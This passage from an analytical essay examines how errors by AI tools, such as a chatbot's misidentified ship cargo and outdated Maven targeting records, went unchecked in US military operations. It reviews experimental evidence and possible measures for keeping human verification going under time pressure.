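In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing anonymous sources.

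The analyst who wrote the report worked for US Special Operations Command. Feng (2026) summarises CNN's reporting on the method in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The analyst used a chatbot to combine open-source material with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, then used AI again to turn the result into a report. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

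Some parts of the story have more sources than others. In the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying, and Central Command did not immediately comment.

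The analyst appears to have made a commission error, and probably relied too heavily on the chatbot, because the manifest data that could have exposed the mistake was apparently among the material the analyst had given it. But it isn't clear how easy the mistake was to spot. The name of a chemical or a machine part may mean nothing to someone without technical training, and many such goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. An analyst who reread the manifest might have found nothing obviously wrong with the chatbot's interpretation, and would then have needed to check it with a specialist.

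The second use of AI could have made the error harder for others to notice. Chatbots write fluently, and a draft in the standard format of an intelligence report looks as if someone has weighed the evidence. Officials reviewing the report discovered AI's part in it only when they investigated further, which suggests that nothing on the document had alerted them. A label like the one the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts on its machine-generated products might have prompted questions sooner.

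The coverage does not establish that the analyst was in a hurry. The war makes this plausible, but CNN's sources reportedly described neither a deadline nor a heavy workload. Feng quotes Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, on the risks that arise "when speed takes precedence over verification", but Shen was speaking generally about military AI and had no inside knowledge of the case. The analyst may equally have trusted the chatbot too much, lacked the expertise to judge its answer or assumed that someone else would check. Senior officials were also pressing the armed forces to use more AI. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to it.

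The officials who caught the error did have a deadline, if the sources are right, because aircraft were already flying when they went back to the report. That they checked anyway fits the cost-benefit account of verification, since boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds could have led to a war, a far greater harm than an hour's delay. The check may also have been a routine step before any boarding, or one official may have had doubts. CNN's sources don't appear to have explained what prompted it.

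Whatever the reason, apparently no one compared the report's main claim with the evidence until the report had passed from the analyst to its readers and then to the planners of a military operation. If the report had only added a line to a database or a briefing, there might have been no operation to prompt a second look, and the false claim could still be there.

### How much pressure contributed

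The ship case most resembles the laboratory experiments because one person accepted a machine's wrong answer, but it is the only case with no evidence of pressure. Pressure is better documented in the Lavender and Minab accounts, but it acted mainly on commanders. They reportedly decided that their staff could skip a fuller check, for a whole class of targets in Gaza and for a list of old records before Minab. Experiments on how students divide their attention between two screens provide little evidence about such decisions.

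Commanders were also partly responsible for the deadlines. The US chose when to attack Iran, and could have attacked fewer targets on the first day or started later. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If Feldstein is right, the software caused some of the time pressure, because commanders wanted longer target lists once they could build them faster.

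All three cases show that an unchecked false claim can pass from a database to a missile or from a chatbot to a boarding party, but they don't show how often this happens. Journalists hear about disasters and near-disasters, while no one writes a story when an analyst spots and deletes a wrong label on a quiet afternoon. The ship report is a partial exception, but it became news only because the military had almost acted on it.

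The cases also cannot show how much of the problem pressure caused, because that depends on how often analysts fail to check outputs without it. Suppose that in a busy week of wartime, analysts fail to check 40 of every 100 wrong outputs. Pressure accounts for only five of those 40 if analysts fail to check 35 of every 100 in peacetime, but for 35 if the peacetime figure is five. Investigators who examined a single error from that week would find a busy analyst who had not opened the image in both scenarios, so they could not tell which was true.

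A war can also produce more errors without making anyone less careful. If analysts miss one wrong output for every 100 outputs they handle, a team that handles 100 a week will miss one a week. If the team gains enough staff to handle 1,000 a day to the same standard, it will miss ten a day. Some of these errors will become public, and checking will seem to have collapsed.

The limited evidence about checking in calmer periods is mixed. The Israeli officers remembered much more thorough checks before the war, though for a different kind of target. In Minab, reviewers with no known deadline revalidated a school as a military site more than once. There is no information about how the analyst in the ship case worked in quieter months.

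The Pentagon may already have better evidence. If its targeting platform logged the warnings about old intelligence, investigators could compare how often commanders bypassed them in the year before the war and in the weeks around 28 February. A sharp rise would be good evidence that pressure reduced checking. If commanders were already bypassing most of the warnings before the war, then the war only exposed an existing habit.

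## Measures meant to keep checking going under pressure

Most measures meant to keep people checking also give them more to do, such as reading an explanation or opening a second source. A measure that works in an unhurried laboratory may therefore fail when an analyst is busy and needs it most. Few experiments have tested such measures with little time or a heavy workload, but Swaroop and colleagues did so in a puzzle experiment. Under a deadline, showing people the advice only after they had given a first answer seemed to limit over-reliance but made them slower.

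### Explaining the advice

Transparency, meaning that software shows how it arrived at a recommendation, might help an analyst spot a wrong one. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether it can make up for a tight deadline. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice, and saw either more or less information about its basis. They had 25 seconds in one condition and 12 in the other.

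People given 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The accuracy measure counts both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as mistakes. Salatino and colleagues write in their summary that hurried people noticed fewer of the automation's errors, so at least some of the loss came from accepting wrong advice. More information improved accuracy and increased trust, but it did not offset the effect of the deadline.

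More information can help people in a hurry even if it doesn't reduce the effect of the deadline. Suppose people with less information are right on 80% of missions when they have 25 seconds and 70% when they have 12. If more information adds five percentage points under either limit, those figures rise to 85% and 75%, which are still ten points apart.

Transparency may also help least when the software is usually right. Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 students and other volunteers a similar task, with up to 60 seconds for each of 120 missions. The software sometimes left a hazard, such as a thunderstorm, out of its calculations or got its effect wrong. Everyone saw the software's scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards were included and how much each one changed the scores, and could compare this with the hazards on the map.

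When the software was right 65% of the time, people tended to reject too much correct advice, and the extra information removed this problem. It didn't help when the software was right 90% of the time and people tended to accept its wrong advice. They had probably stopped looking closely because the software was right so often, and if so, they would not have read a better explanation.

People may rely on an explanation instead of checking the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but took a small penalty for doing so. Those who saw more information about the advice verified it less, and their decisions were no more accurate.

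### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

An easier measure is to tell people beforehand that the software makes mistakes, or that they are responsible for the decision. *Check the box!* (2023) compared these instructions in a simulated hiring task. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and picked the best five for each. For each job, the researchers had made the dashboard overrate two applicants and underrate a third. Participants could discover these errors only by opening pages about individual applicants, and a program recorded which pages they opened.

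One group read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. Another read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked.

The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15.2 pages of further detail about applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on applicants' interview transcripts, compared with 15. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking.

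The warned group did not pick significantly more of the right applicants, but every group averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement. The groups opened about the same number of main applicant pages. The warned group more often opened the pages of further detail, which contained charts of how well an applicant matched the job. If the dashboard calculated these charts, opening them partly meant consulting the same machine again. The warned group still rated its own choices more highly than the control group did (4.3 against 3.7 out of 5), so the warning may have made people more confident without making them more accurate.

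The experiment gave everyone the same limit of ten minutes per job, so it doesn't show whether a warning still works when people barely have time to act on it.

*Check the box!* also reviews earlier flight-simulation experiments by Skitka and colleagues. In one, making people accountable for their overall performance did reduce automation bias. The difference may arise because people check more when they are accountable for how they reached a decision than when they are accountable for its outcome. In another experiment, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. If the same is true of analysts, requiring a second signature may do little to reduce the bias.

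The paper suggests planting errors in working systems and pointing out the ones people miss. This fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that students who had seen their aid fail early opened more of the necessary readings. Planted errors would also show what share of errors analysts catch, but in a targeting system someone would have to make sure nobody acted on them.

### Changes at US Central Command

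According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System after the Minab strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The command also uses more open-source intelligence and has strengthened its review of planned targets before it authorises strikes.

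These changes address one reported cause of the strike, which was that staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence and it didn't. They could also save analysts work, because software can compare thousands of records with recent information much faster than people can.

But someone still has to resolve each flag. If Maven flagged 200 of 1,000 planned targets and each flag took half an hour to resolve, that would add 100 hours of work. Commanders in a hurry might also bypass the flags, and the published account of the changes mentions no rule against that. Central Command does not appear to have published figures on how many errors the new version finds or misses.

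The new flags could also lead people to check less. Now that Maven officially flags inconsistencies, staff have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike. Suppose Maven catches 80% of outdated records and analysts working without it would catch 70%. If the analysts kept checking and caught 70% of what Maven missed, only 6% would get through, compared with 20% if they stopped. Missing 20% is still better than the 30% that analysts alone would miss, but it gives up most of the possible gain.

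Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst who learns from a flag that a building is now a school can remove it from that day's list, but the old record stays in the database until someone updates it. The 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the target database.

### Whether a second machine check is independent

A second machine check counts as verification only if it uses evidence that the first machine didn't. Suppose a target list contains 100 wrong entries, 60 because a record is out of date and 40 because software misread an image. A second system that uses the same records but rereads the images might catch 80% of the misreadings and none of the outdated records, leaving 68 errors. If it also compared each record with new imagery and caught 80% of the outdated ones, 20 errors would remain. Rereading the images would help less if both systems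 used the same image-recognition model, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

People have the same problem. Military experts told Albergotti that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a detailed comparison of satellite images before the Minab strike. Without one, reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI systems can amplify existing failures without creating them. A second check based on the same bad record could amplify an error by making the record look confirmed.

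Better evidence about the school was available, and Just Security notes that the school had been online for years. Defense One (2026) argues that Central Command was acquiring targets too quickly to verify the Defense Intelligence Agency's official record against National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency data. Comparing the two would have been a more independent check than looking at the record again, but Defense One infers the effect of speed from the fact that the check failed.

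Some targeting experts have proposed software that compares the military's database with public services such as Google Maps and flags mismatches for a person to review, according to The Decoder. These services are independent of the database, but they leave out many buildings, so finding no school on the map is weak evidence that there isn't one. An adversary could also add a false school to the map to protect a missile store. A mismatch is a good reason to look at recent imagery, but it doesn't prove what a building is.

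### Dividing a fixed number of checking minutes

If analysts can't check everything, they can check the outputs with the most serious consequences and a random sample of the rest. Suppose software produces 1,000 labels a day, 5% of them wrong, and analysts have 400 minutes for checking. A full check finds 80% of errors and takes four minutes, so they can make 100 checks. Fifty of the labels could lead to a strike. A missed error causes a loss of 2,000 in one of these labels and 50 in any other.

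Checking a label that could lead to a strike prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 2,000 = 80, compared with 2 for any other label.

| How analysts choose the 100 labels | Strike labels checked | Other labels checked | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 5 | 95 | 590 |
| All strike labels, plus 50 others at random | 50 | 50 | 4,100 |

The 50 random checks in the second row would find about two errors a day and prevent a loss of only 100. They are useful mainly for measuring how often the software is wrong about ordinary labels, which nobody would otherwise check. The table below shows what analysts could conclude about the true error rate with 95% confidence, allowing for errors that a check misses.

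| Random checks | Errors found | Likely range of the true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 2 | 0.6% to 17% |
| 250 (five days) | 10 | 2.4% to 9% |
| 1,000 (twenty days) | 40 | 3.6% to 6.8% |

One day's sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, but it can reveal a sudden change. If an adversary's decoys raised the error rate from 5% to 25%, the analysts would find about ten errors a day instead of two, and would probably notice at once. A rise from 5% to 7% could take several weeks to detect.

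The analysts have to choose the sample at random. Picking labels that look doubtful will turn up more errors but overestimate the software's error rate, while picking the labels that are quickest to check will probably underestimate it. A random sample can also catch errors that make something important look trivial. A launcher that the software has labelled a fuel lorry won't be among the strike labels, so analysts can find it only through the random sample. To learn about objects the software never labelled, they would have to sample unflagged images too.

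On a busy day, the random sample is the easiest check to drop. If 100 labels could lead to a strike, checking them all takes all 400 minutes. Keeping ten random checks would leave ten strike labels unchecked, at an average loss of 800, in return for a gain of 20 and some information about the software. Postponing those ten strikes until the next day would avoid this choice.

People seem able to concentrate their checking on decisions with higher stakes. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants used the calculator more often and rejected more of the wrong advice when more money was at stake. They also reported a higher workload for these decisions. The experiment did not vary the deadline. In the supervisory-control experiment, however, eye tracking showed that people looked about equally often at displays that failed often and displays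 that rarely failed. Analysts may therefore need a rule or a tool to tell them what to check. Random checks by analysts under a deadline appear to be untested.

### Mandatory checks, staffing and thresholds

In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions. One objection is that a mandatory check can turn into routine approval. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, but Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding.

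At 5,000 targets a day, checking each one for ten minutes would take 104 people eight hours. A team of 20 would have less than two minutes per target. The team could still approve every target, as the rule required, but it couldn't do the check the rule was meant to guarantee.

If the team spent the full ten minutes on each target, it would check 960 a day and the other 4,040 would have to wait. The other objection to checking is that it causes dangerous delay. A mobile launcher might fire or drive away in the meantime, and Defense One notes that Maven's speed helps US forces move faster than an enemy can react. The objection is much weaker for buildings, which will usually still be there the next day.

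Armed forces can change the number of checkers and the number of targets, which both objections treat as fixed. The US military used to do more to staff this work. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) describes improvements in recent years that included multiple intelligence sources, teams to advise on the civilian surroundings and confirmation that a target was lawful before anyone approved a strike. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that a programme begun in 2022 called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and detailed analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year, although nobody can test that.

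New staff take time to train. Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades, so a command couldn't expect to find another 84 qualified people in the first week of a war.

Commanders can change the threshold for acting on a target much faster. For example, they could keep a fixed target off the strike list until an analyst had compared it with imagery from the past month. A shortage of time would then reduce the number of strikes instead of the amount of checking. In the drone simulation by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the software's classifications stood if a student ran out of time.

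With a stricter threshold, some real targets would escape. The threshold also works only if commanders keep to it when they want more strikes. Warnings about old intelligence were already in place before the attack on Iran, but Cohen's sources said senior commanders chose to ignore them.
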